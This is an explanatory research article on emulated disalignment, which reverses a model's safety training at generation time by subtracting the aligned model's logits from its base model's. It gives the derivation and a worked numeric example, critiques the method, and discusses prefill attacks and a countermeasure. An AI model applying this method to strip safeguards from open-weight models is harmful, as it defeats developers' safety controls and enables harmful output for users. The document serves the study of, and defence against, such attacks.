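# Emulated disalignment: reversing a language model's safety training by contrasting it with its base model

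## What are base models and aligned models, and what does it mean to contrast them?

Emulated disalignment (ED) reverses a language model's safety training while the model generates text, without further training. It needs two versions of the model. The base model is the version before safety training, and the aligned model is the version developers have trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. At each step, ED compares the two versions' predictions for the next word and moves the output away from what safety training favoured. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents this as an attack to which openly published models are especially exposed. Zhanhui Zhou and six colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory posted the paper in February 2024, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award that August at ACL 2024, a major conference on computational linguistics.

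### How a language model generates text

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model's output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary.

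The network does not compute these probabilities directly. It first computes a logit for each token, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A function with the name softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. In the textbook's example "all" is 4/3 times as probable as "the", so its logit must be higher by the natural logarithm of 4/3, about 0.29. It also follows that adding two models' logits amounts to multiplying their probabilities token by token and then rescaling so that they sum to 1. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities. Every method described below rests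 on this bit of arithmetic.

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the output distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the textbook's model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Each token affects every later distribution, so an unusual choice near the start can lead to a very different response.

Most programs adjust the distribution slightly before they draw a token from it. Top-*k* sampling discards all but the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total. Both methods exist because many of the improbable tokens are nonsense.

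### What training adds to a base model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to make the correct token more probable. The resulting base model has acquired a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the example of a message from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. The base version of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, simply continues the text, because nothing has marked the message as one side of a conversation.

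Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, where a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. In their example, the instruction is a question about embezzlement, the chosen response declines to help, and the rejected one starts to explain how to do it. Training makes the refusal more probable and the explanation less probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A finished chat model therefore differs from its base model in several ways besides safety.

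Safety training also has unintended effects. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the responses in safety-training data into a stock statement of refusal and a rationale for it. They found that the stock statements push models to rely on surface cues, so a model may refuse a harmless question about where to shoot a good photo. Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals while keeping safety at about the same level.

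A base model often continues a harmful text where the aligned model refuses, because pretraining rewards likely continuations whatever they contain. After several hateful statements in a row, another one is likely. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave models lists of hateful statements, a task on which the right behaviour is not to add another. Llama-2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the trained numbers in a network) produced toxic text 70.4% and 67.4% of the time, respectively. The chat versions of the same models did so 0% of the time.

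Base models also refuse harmful requests, though less often than aligned models. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, put 100 harmful requests to three base models and looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of each response. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. They may refuse because people on the internet often write that they cannot help with something. ChatGPT transcripts that leaked into newer training data may also contribute, but they can't fully explain the refusals, because the first Llama model, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the time, more bluntly and often by claiming not to understand. Refusal rates vary a good deal between models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, measured rates of 48% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B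 and 16% for Mistral-7B. On a separate set of harmful requests, the three complied between a third and a half of the time.

Some researchers now deliberately build safety into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and used them as pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models before any later training and found that safety reflections in the pretraining data cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a variant of the method. So "base" is best read as a relative term. Zhou and colleagues use it that way. They require only a model from before safety training, and one of theirs, Alpaca, had already been instruction-tuned.

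### Contrasting the two

A matched pair is a base model and the aligned model that developers made from it, both available to the same person. Contrasting them means running both on the same text and comparing the probabilities they give to each possible next token. The usual measure is the log-ratio, which is the token's log-probability under the aligned model minus its log-probability under the base model.

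Suppose that after a harmful request, a base model gives a probability of 0.2 to a token that begins an apology and 0.6 to a token that begins a compliant answer, while the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.2), about 1.5, for the apologetic token and ln(0.05/0.6), about −2.5, for the compliant one. A positive value means that training made the token more probable, a negative value means that it made the token less probable, and a value near zero means that the probability changed little. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this difference in log-probabilities the "behavior delta".

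The changes tend to cluster at the start of a response. Qi and colleagues (2024) found this for safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found something similar for reinforcement learning on mathematics in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. When they ran a base model and its further-trained version over identical text, their distributions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that.

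The first few tokens of a response can strongly affect whether it is harmful, because every later token depends on them. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had the base model Olmo-3-7B answer unsafe requests from fixed openings. Two openings that contained the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful responses 42.4% and 0.2% of the time. It seems likely, then, that safety training works in good part by making the first few words of a refusal probable, after which the rest of the refusal is the natural continuation.

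### Open weights

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that anyone can run it on their own machine. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and users can reach it only through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). The developer of a closed model also decides how much of the output distribution users can see.

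Someone who runs an open-weight model locally has no such limit. Softmax is computed from the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so the full list is in the machine's memory at every step. Separate code then draws the token, and the user controls that code. Top-*k* and nucleus sampling already alter the distribution at this point. The user can apply any other arithmetic there, including combining the logits with those of a second model, without changing either model's weights. The two models need a common vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens, and matched pairs normally have one.

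### Earlier ways of combining models

Researchers developed this kind of arithmetic to improve models. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added the logits of an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text to a model's own logits and subtracted those of an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. A multiplier, α, on the difference between expert and anti-expert set the strength of the steering. With an expert and anti-expert trained on comments that people had rated for toxicity, the method reduced the chance that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to about 13%. The method also worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step.

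Liu and colleagues tried a variant with no expert, in which they only steered the base model away from the anti-expert. Toxicity still fell, to 19%, but the text became noticeably less fluent. They suspected that contrasting a base model with an anti-expert is less effective than contrasting two models fine-tuned on the same kind of text.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) dropped the special training in *Contrastive Decoding*. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert", where "expert" now means only the bigger and better model. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction penalises those faults.

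Contrasting two models can also favour nonsense. In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert gives a nonsensical token a probability of about three in a billion, but the amateur's probability is tens of thousands of times smaller, so the token gets the highest score of all. They therefore allowed only tokens that the expert considered at least a tenth as probable as its top choice. Human judges then preferred the results to nucleus sampling for coherence by 2.6 to 1. Methods that subtract one model's scores from another's generally run this risk, because a large ratio between two tiny probabilities is weak evidence that a token makes sense.

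Liu and colleagues introduced proxy-tuning in January 2024, in the paper that reported the Llama-2 toxicity figures given earlier. They took the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of the same model before tuning, and added it to the logits of a large base model. In effect, this transferred the result of alignment training from the small model to the large one. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the method steered a base model ten times the size and closed 88% of the gap between that base model and its chat version across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Toxic output on the hateful lists fell from 67.4% to zero.

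### Reversing the direction

Someone who can add the difference between an aligned model and its base model can also subtract it. Emulated disalignment (ED) does this with the DExperts variant that has no expert, using the aligned model as the anti-expert, so that generation starts from the base model and moves away from the refusals and cautions that training instilled. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, which usually relies on a cleverly worded prompt to get an aligned model to produce harmful output. ED starts from a base model that would often comply anyway and uses the aligned model to make its output more harmful. Their central idea is that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm someone can do by reversing it, because the contrast with the base model shows in detail what the developers were trying to prevent.

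## Why does subtracting the aligned model reverse its training?

The most common form of alignment training solves an optimisation problem whose solution is a simple formula. Emulated disalignment (ED) comes from reversing the goal of that problem and solving it again. The resulting formula is exact for whole responses, but a program that generates one token at a time can only approximate it.

### Alignment as a trade-off

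Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a reward function, r(x, y), which scores each response y to a prompt x. Developers usually get this function by training a separate network on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it scores the chosen response higher. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high average score.

A high score can't be the only goal. The model would end up giving the single top-scoring response every time, and a reward network is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers prevent both problems by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

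KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / base(y)]

Here π is the model in training, π(y) and base(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole response y after the prompt, and the sum runs over all possible responses. In other words, KL divergence is the log-ratio averaged over the responses that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

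average reward − β · KL(π ‖ base)

where β sets how much a given departure from the base model costs. Only the size of the reward relative to β matters, so Zhou and colleagues divide the reward by β and leave β out of their formulas. The best possible model is then

aligned(y) = base(y) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of base(y) · exp(r(x, y)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

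The objective is the average of r(x, y) + log base(y) − log π(y) over responses drawn from π. By the formula above, the first two terms sum to log Z(x) + log aligned(y), so the objective equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ aligned). Training can't change log Z(x), so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens when π is exactly the aligned model.

Alignment in this idealised form therefore reweights the responses the base model can already produce. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by *e*, about 2.7. If the base model gives a response zero probability, no reward can make it more likely.

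### Working back to the reward

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = log [aligned(y) / base(y)] + log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio for the whole response, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a constant doesn't affect the outcome, because it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. The method therefore doesn't need to compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response and would take far too much computation.

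They used this result to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model without a reward network. Developers train the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, using the log-ratio as the reward. The standard model of human choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z(x) cancels. They also proved that this substitution loses no generality, because under mild assumptions any reward function of the usual kind matches the log-ratio between some model and the base model, up to a constant for each prompt.

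The log-ratio interpreted this way is called the implicit reward. Anyone with a matched pair of base and aligned models can calculate it for any response, even if the developer never publishes the reward network used in training.

### Adding the difference

Mitchell and colleagues built a way of generating text on this idea and named it emulated fine-tuning. They treat the log-probabilities of any fine-tuned model as the sum of two parts: the log-probabilities of its base model, which carry what pretraining taught, and the behaviour delta, which carries what fine-tuning changed. Since the parts are separate, they can come from models of different sizes:

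large base + (small aligned − small base)

This uses the same arithmetic as proxy-tuning and adds a theory to explain it. The result approximates the model we would get by training the large model on the small model's implicit reward.

One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right city. The small base model spreads its probability over two cities and his year of birth, so the delta between the small models lowers the probability of the year and keeps the cities. The large base model can identify the right city but may answer with the year instead. Adding the delta to the large model produces the right city.

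The tests used three families of models, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a small pair's delta to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Adding a large pair's delta to a small base model improved helpfulness more. These results fit the common view that a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and its manner mostly from later training.

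In a further experiment, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless. They then mixed the two implicit rewards in different proportions during generation, which smoothly shifted the balance between helpful and harmful responses without retraining. So a user can scale the delta up or down after training, and the arithmetic also allows a negative multiplier.

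### Reversing the sign

Zhou and colleagues give the implicit reward a negative weight. They define direct disalignment as training a model to maximise

−α · average reward − KL(π ‖ base)

where the amplification strength α is a positive number. The penalty still ties the model to the base model, which keeps the text fluent, but now the training would look for responses that alignment made less likely. This is the original problem with −α·r in place of r, so the solution has the same form:

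disaligned(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(−α · r(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with rescaling left to the end. Replacing r with the log-ratio, and dropping the constant, gives

disaligned(y) ∝ base(y)^(α+1) / aligned(y)^α

The reward has disappeared from the formula, and only the two models' probabilities remain. In principle, then, someone could sample from the disaligned model without ever training it. In logarithms the formula is

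log disaligned = log base + α · (log base − log aligned) + constant

At α = 1, this is twice the base model minus the aligned model. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to −1 gives the aligned model.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same month, uses this family of models to approximate the effect of a stronger or weaker KL penalty without training the model again. It gives the aligned model's logits a weight of λ and the base model's a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 2, the result approximates training with half the penalty. ED is the case λ = −α, which goes past the base model in the direction away from the aligned model.

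They illustrated the scale with one request for help with fraud. At λ = 0 the model complied. At λ = 1/6 it wrote that it did not condone crime, then gave a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised strongly against the idea. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence, which shows that exaggerating the difference between two models can damage the text even when it pushes the model toward safety.

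### A four-token example

ED applies the formula to next-token probabilities as it generates text. Suppose that only four tokens can follow a harmful request: "Sorry", "Sure", "Well" and a symbol that makes no sense there. The numbers below are invented.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | Stray symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 50% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Aligned model | 90% | 5% | 4.9999% | 0.0001% |
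| ED, α = 0.5 | 3.9% | 64.8% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| ED, α = 1 | 0.6% | 63.8% | 22.8% | 12.8% |
| ED, α = 2 | 0.001% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 94.3% |

At α = 1, each token's weight is its squared base probability divided by its aligned probability. The weights are 0.2²/0.9 = 0.044 for "Sorry", 0.5²/0.05 = 5 for "Sure", about 1.79 for "Well" and 0.001²/0.000001 = 1 for the symbol. Dividing each weight by their total, 7.83, gives the percentages in the table.

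With α at 0.5, the method works as intended. The chance of an apology falls from one in five to about one in 25, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to "Sure". The symbol becomes 13 times as likely but is still rare.

Doubling α to 1 does not raise the probability of "Sure" any further, because "Sorry" had little probability left to take. Instead, the symbol becomes more likely and everything else less likely, so the symbol is now drawn about one time in eight. If every step had these odds, a 20-token response would have only a 7% chance of avoiding it.

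At α = 2 the output is almost all nonsense because alignment training made the symbol a thousand times less likely but "Sure" only ten times less likely. Each extra unit of α therefore multiplies the symbol's weight by 1,000 and that of "Sure" by 10. The base model gives the symbol a low probability, so "Sure" stays ahead at first, but the symbol overtakes it once α passes about 1.35. In real models, Zhou and colleagues also saw the harmful rate rise with α and then fall.

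The meaningless symbol has an implicit reward of about −6.9, compared with −2.3 for "Sure". This is the lowest reward of the four responses, so training a model to minimise the reward should favour the symbol most. Only the KL penalty keeps such tokens rare, and raising α weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

Mitchell and colleagues worried about this risk in their own method and tried ignoring the ratio between the large and small base models for tokens outside the fine-tuned model's most probable choices. This made little difference. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt with the mildest cutoff and rose to about 0.35 with stricter ones. But they applied the difference at its ordinary strength, in the direction of training.

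### From whole responses to single tokens

The derivation gives a probability for each complete response. Computing that probability exactly would require adding up the weights of all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. ED avoids this sum by applying the formula to one token at a time, as emulated fine-tuning does. Zhou and colleagues describe this token-by-token step as an approximation and the derivation before it as exact.

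Simple algebra shows what the approximation leaves out. Under the exact rule, the probability of choosing token *a* next is the total probability of all complete responses that go on from *a*:

exact(a) ∝ [base(a)^(α+1) / aligned(a)^α] · S(a)

S(a) = Σ base(c | a)^(α+1) / aligned(c | a)^α

where *c* runs over every possible continuation after *a*. ED keeps the part in brackets and drops S(a).

S(a) measures how much the two models disagree about what comes after *a*. The standard tool for this is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions p and q. At order w it equals log(Σ p^w · q^(1−w)) / (w − 1), and it approaches KL divergence as w approaches 1. Setting w to α + 1 gives

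S(a) = exp(α × the Rényi divergence of order α + 1 between the base and aligned continuations)

If the models agree completely about what follows *a*, then S(a) is 1. The more they disagree, the larger it gets.

Suppose each model is equally likely to open with token A or token B. After A, the two models continue in the same way. After B, the base model complies 90% of the time and refuses 10%, while the aligned model does the reverse. At α = 1, S(A) is 1 and S(B) is 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, about 8.1. ED makes A and B equally likely, whereas the exact rule makes B about eight times as likely as A, because B leads to a point where the base model often does what alignment training discouraged.

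In one sense, a token's log-ratio does reflect what can follow it. *TreeBoN* (2024) restates a result from reinforcement learning, which it uses to guide text generation, that a token's log-ratio is proportional to how much the token changes the aligned model's expected future reward. But this assumes that the aligned model will write the rest. After B, the aligned model would usually recover and refuse, so B doesn't lower the expected reward much. A model trained to minimise the reward would continue differently, and ED's rule for single tokens doesn't take this into account.

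The gap can be large in other uses of the same shortcut. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" by its probabilities after "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. They compared the results for 200 completions with the scores GPT-2 gave when the prompt asked directly for a physicist and author. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave a correlation of 0.958. The shortcut, multiplying token by token, gave 0.090, partly because it favoured vague openings that suit either prompt, such as the start of "a great guy", over names like Carl Sagan.

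Something similar happens with a single model in a toy problem from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), where the model can either guess an answer or plan first. Raising the probability of each token to the fourth power makes it guess almost every time, but raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power makes it plan. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that the rule for whole responses generally favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while the rule for single tokens favours those with many unlikely ones. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the exact size of the difference between the two rules and conclude that no low-compute local rule can remove it without information about the possible continuations.

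The closest parallel is classifier-free guidance in image generation, which makes an image follow its text prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt. Its formula has the same form as ED's, with the prompted predictions in place of the base model's and the unprompted ones in place of the aligned model's. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance leaves out a Rényi divergence term of the same kind. In the paper's one-dimensional example, leaving it out made the samples pile up on one peak of the distribution and miss others. The missing term shrinks as the image nears completion, and in text it disappears at the last token because no text follows.

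Zhou and colleagues note that a theorem puts a loose limit on the approximation's error. The theorem comes from *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), in which Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues combined robot skills by averaging the scores that each skill gave to possible actions. A robot arm that had separately learned to stack Lego blocks and to avoid an obstacle did both in all ten trials when the scores were averaged. They proved that the loss from averaging shrinks as the two skills become more alike, and called their bound "likely quite loose".

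That theorem is little reassurance about ED, because it covers averaging two rewards, while ED subtracts one model from another. The sum that corresponds to S(a) is at most 1 when the weights average two models, but when they subtract, it is at least 1 and has no upper limit. The term that ED omits can be very large if the aligned model gives almost no probability to some continuations that are likely under the base model.

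There are also reasons to think the shortcut often works well enough. Liu and colleagues used it to align models and found that the results behaved very much like models retrained from scratch. The missing term also matters only when it differs between the candidate tokens. Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes the first few tokens of a response most, so the two models may assign nearly the same probabilities to the rest, whatever the opening. That would keep S(a) near 1 for most tokens, though small differences can still add up over a long response.

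The abstract of the ED paper says that sampling from the combined distribution "provably emulates" training a model to minimise a safety reward. The proof covers the distribution over whole responses. The program that people can run only approximates this result, and only experiments can show how closely.

### The same algebra works for any pair

The word "safety" in that claim needs separate justification. If two models, p and q, give non-zero probability to the same set of responses, we can define a reward r = log(q/p). Then p · exp(r) equals q, and Z is 1. So q is the optimal "aligned" version of p for that reward, however its developers made it. Any two models with a common vocabulary meet this condition, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

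*From r to Q* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for single tokens, that every language model is the best possible solution for some reward function. Mitchell and colleagues relied on this when they used Vicuna, which its developers trained without a reward function, to imitate ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Someone can use ED without knowing how the aligned model's developers trained it.

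For the same reason, the derivation can't show what the implicit reward measures. The same proof would apply to a base model trained to answer only in French. The log-ratio would then be a reward for French, and subtracting the French model would produce text with less French than the base model's.

With a real matched pair, the log-ratio includes everything that changed between the two models. The implicit reward would match the one developers wrote down only if training had maximised that reward alone and reached the optimum. Chat training teaches much besides safety, so reversing the difference also reverses instruction-following, tone and formatting. Zhou and colleagues partly accept this, saying that their argument predicts harmful output only for harmful requests, because on an ordinary question the reversed reward mainly makes the answer less helpful. Even for harmful requests, the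 algebra doesn't show whether the two models differ most in whether they refuse or comply or, as with the stray symbol, in whether they produce sense or nonsense.

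## Does the difference between the two models measure safety?

The log-ratio carries information about safety, along with everything else that alignment training changes, so ED's output depends on how much of the difference between the two models concerns safety.

### A check against human preferences

Zhou and colleagues used the log-ratio to score responses to harmful queries from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which records people's choices between pairs of responses. For each query, they scored the response people preferred ("safe"), the one people rejected ("harmful"), and a rejected response to a different query. The third response helps to separate harmful wording from a harmful answer to the question asked. In several model families, safe responses consistently scored higher than harmful ones.

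ED depends on this difference measuring safety, but the evidence is thin. The plots show only the lowest 15% of each distribution. It makes sense to look there because ED steers towards low scores, but the distributions could still overlap almost everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the preferred response outscored the rejected one. The labels are also relative, so a preferred response may still be harmful. Length could affect the scores too, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the aligned model gives the dataset's style of writing slightly lower probabilities than the base model does, long responses will end up in the lowest 15% because of their length.

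*RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models, reports accuracy for other models, including chat models trained with DPO, whose log-ratio serves as the score. One of them, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, scored the better response higher in 83.9% of safety comparisons on average, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked a refusal above an answer for 85.7% of the requests that should be refused, and an answer above a refusal for 90.4% of those that should be answered. So a log-ratio can favor either a refusal or an answer, depending on the request. But DPO usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, and the log-ratio compares the trained model with that one. ED often uses a purely pretrained base model, so its log-ratio also reflects all the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant.

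The log-ratio is also sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same preference data. One kind used the log-ratio, and the other added a scoring layer on top of the network's internal representation of the response. The log-ratio models usually did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, although they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Their analysis suggests that training that raises the log-ratio of one response may not affect the log-ratio of a response that means the same in different words, and may even lower it. A low score may therefore mean only that a response lacks the usual words of a refusal.

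### What else alignment training changes

In an early study of these changes, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had aligned models answer 1,000 instructions, always taking the most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens. It was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The base model would have been unlikely to produce the remaining 8% or so. Most of these were stylistic, such as greetings, "However", or the "Here" that introduces a list, but words of refusal and caution, such as "cannot" and "sorry", were also common. Factual content mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

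*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that alignment also suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and makes responses longer, so that one response covers what a base model would spread over several.

Aligned models also produce less varied text. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many next tokens are plausible at each step. Alignment cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If an aligned model puts nearly all its probability on one opening, almost every other opening, including harmless ones, becomes less likely than under the base model. Their log-ratios are then negative, so ED favours all of them.

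The mix of changes depends on the training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis on models trained for reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning did, and a substantial part of that shift seemed to concern content and presentation. The difference between the two models can also reveal the subject of the training data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained partly on false documents about cake baking, and the tokens that had gained most included baking terms and fragments of the documents' capitalised headings.

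Some of the largest differences between two models are on tokens that hardly matter. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the log-probabilities of two chat models, one Llama and one Gemma. The raw differences could be large for "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce, like the stray symbol in the four-token example, so they weighted each difference by the average of the two models' probabilities. When they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the token with the largest weighted difference in Gemma's favour was the Markdown code for bold text, ahead of "Love".

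Developers who use such differences in training face the same problem. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to match a teacher model's responses to harmful requests. Matching the teacher over the whole vocabulary also damaged general abilities, so the method compares the models only on a small set of safety-related tokens, whereas ED compares its two models over the whole vocabulary.

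### Tokens that the base model favours

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the tokens that ED would promote. They call a token "base-favored" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does, so its log-ratio is negative. With harmful requests, the most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, not explicitly harmful ones.

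They also counted base-favoured tokens at each step in two settings. The adversarial setting paired a harmful request with the opening of a compliant response, while the benign setting used ordinary instructions. The first few positions had about 45 base-favoured tokens in the adversarial setting and 30 in the benign one. From about the 15th token onwards, the counts fell to 35 and 25. They presumably cover only the most probable candidates, since the full vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

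Harmful contexts therefore do increase the difference between the models, but much of the difference exists without them. If the benign count is a fair baseline, about two thirds of the early tokens would have appeared anyway. The counts are rough, though, because a comma that drops from 3% to 2% counts as much as a compliant opening that drops from 60% to 5%. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one release newer than the aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with alignment.

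Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore have base-favoured tokens. Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete, but the definition alone doesn't support this.

### The difference is largest at the start

Bach and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. If these figures use natural logarithms, the aligned model typically assigns the tokens it chooses about six times the probability that the base model assigns them at the start, and about 1.6 times later.

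Qi and colleagues, whose *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found the same concentration in earlier models, also showed why the opening matters so much. Refusals are very uniform. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then supplied openings like these to base models and let them continue:

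| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making a base model start a refusal.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own responses, so once nearly all of its responses to harmful requests open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical explanation. If a base model already continues text consistently with the text's opening, the later tokens contribute very little to the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights.

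ED should therefore affect safety most at the start of a response, where it makes a refusal less likely. Later in the response the two models differ less, and more of the remaining difference is probably style. The base model's uncertainty also matters. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and aligned models disagree most often where the base model is uncertain, and at those points a fairly small shift in probabilities can change which token comes next.

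The usual training methods produce this pattern, but others can produce a different one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as changing mainly the first few tokens, but its method has the model assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The changes from training then extend across the assessment and peak near the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety-related requests and low in responses to general ones. For such a model, the log-ratio would come much closer to measuring safety alone, so subtracting it might reverse safety training with less damage to everything else.

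### Applying the difference in the opposite direction

Another test, by Bach and colleagues, shows more directly that the difference carries safety information. At every step, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's logits for the tokens its base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models' logits. This pushes the output further in the direction of alignment training, the opposite of what ED does.

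They tested the result with a prefill attack, which supplies the first few words of a compliant answer so that the model can't begin with its usual refusal. The attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 0.2% of the time with the penalty. Most benchmark scores changed by about a point or less. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 51.6 to 52.4. The largest change was a drop from 53.3 to 48.6 on ToxiGen, a test built from toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

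Penalising a list made up mostly of punctuation and common words has a large effect on safety. The most frequent tokens on the list need not be the most important ones. The penalty also applies at the few points where a response can turn towards refusing or complying, and there it raises the probability of the tokens the aligned model prefers.

The drop to 0.2% probably overstates how well the penalty works. This version of the attack supplied only four tokens. A version with longer openings succeeded 90.1% of the time against the same model, but Bach and colleagues tested it against a retrained model rather than the penalty. The penalty also raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, far above its normal level. The success rate counts only harmful responses, so incoherent text would look like a successful defence. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or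 short answers, so good scores don't show that longer responses stayed readable.

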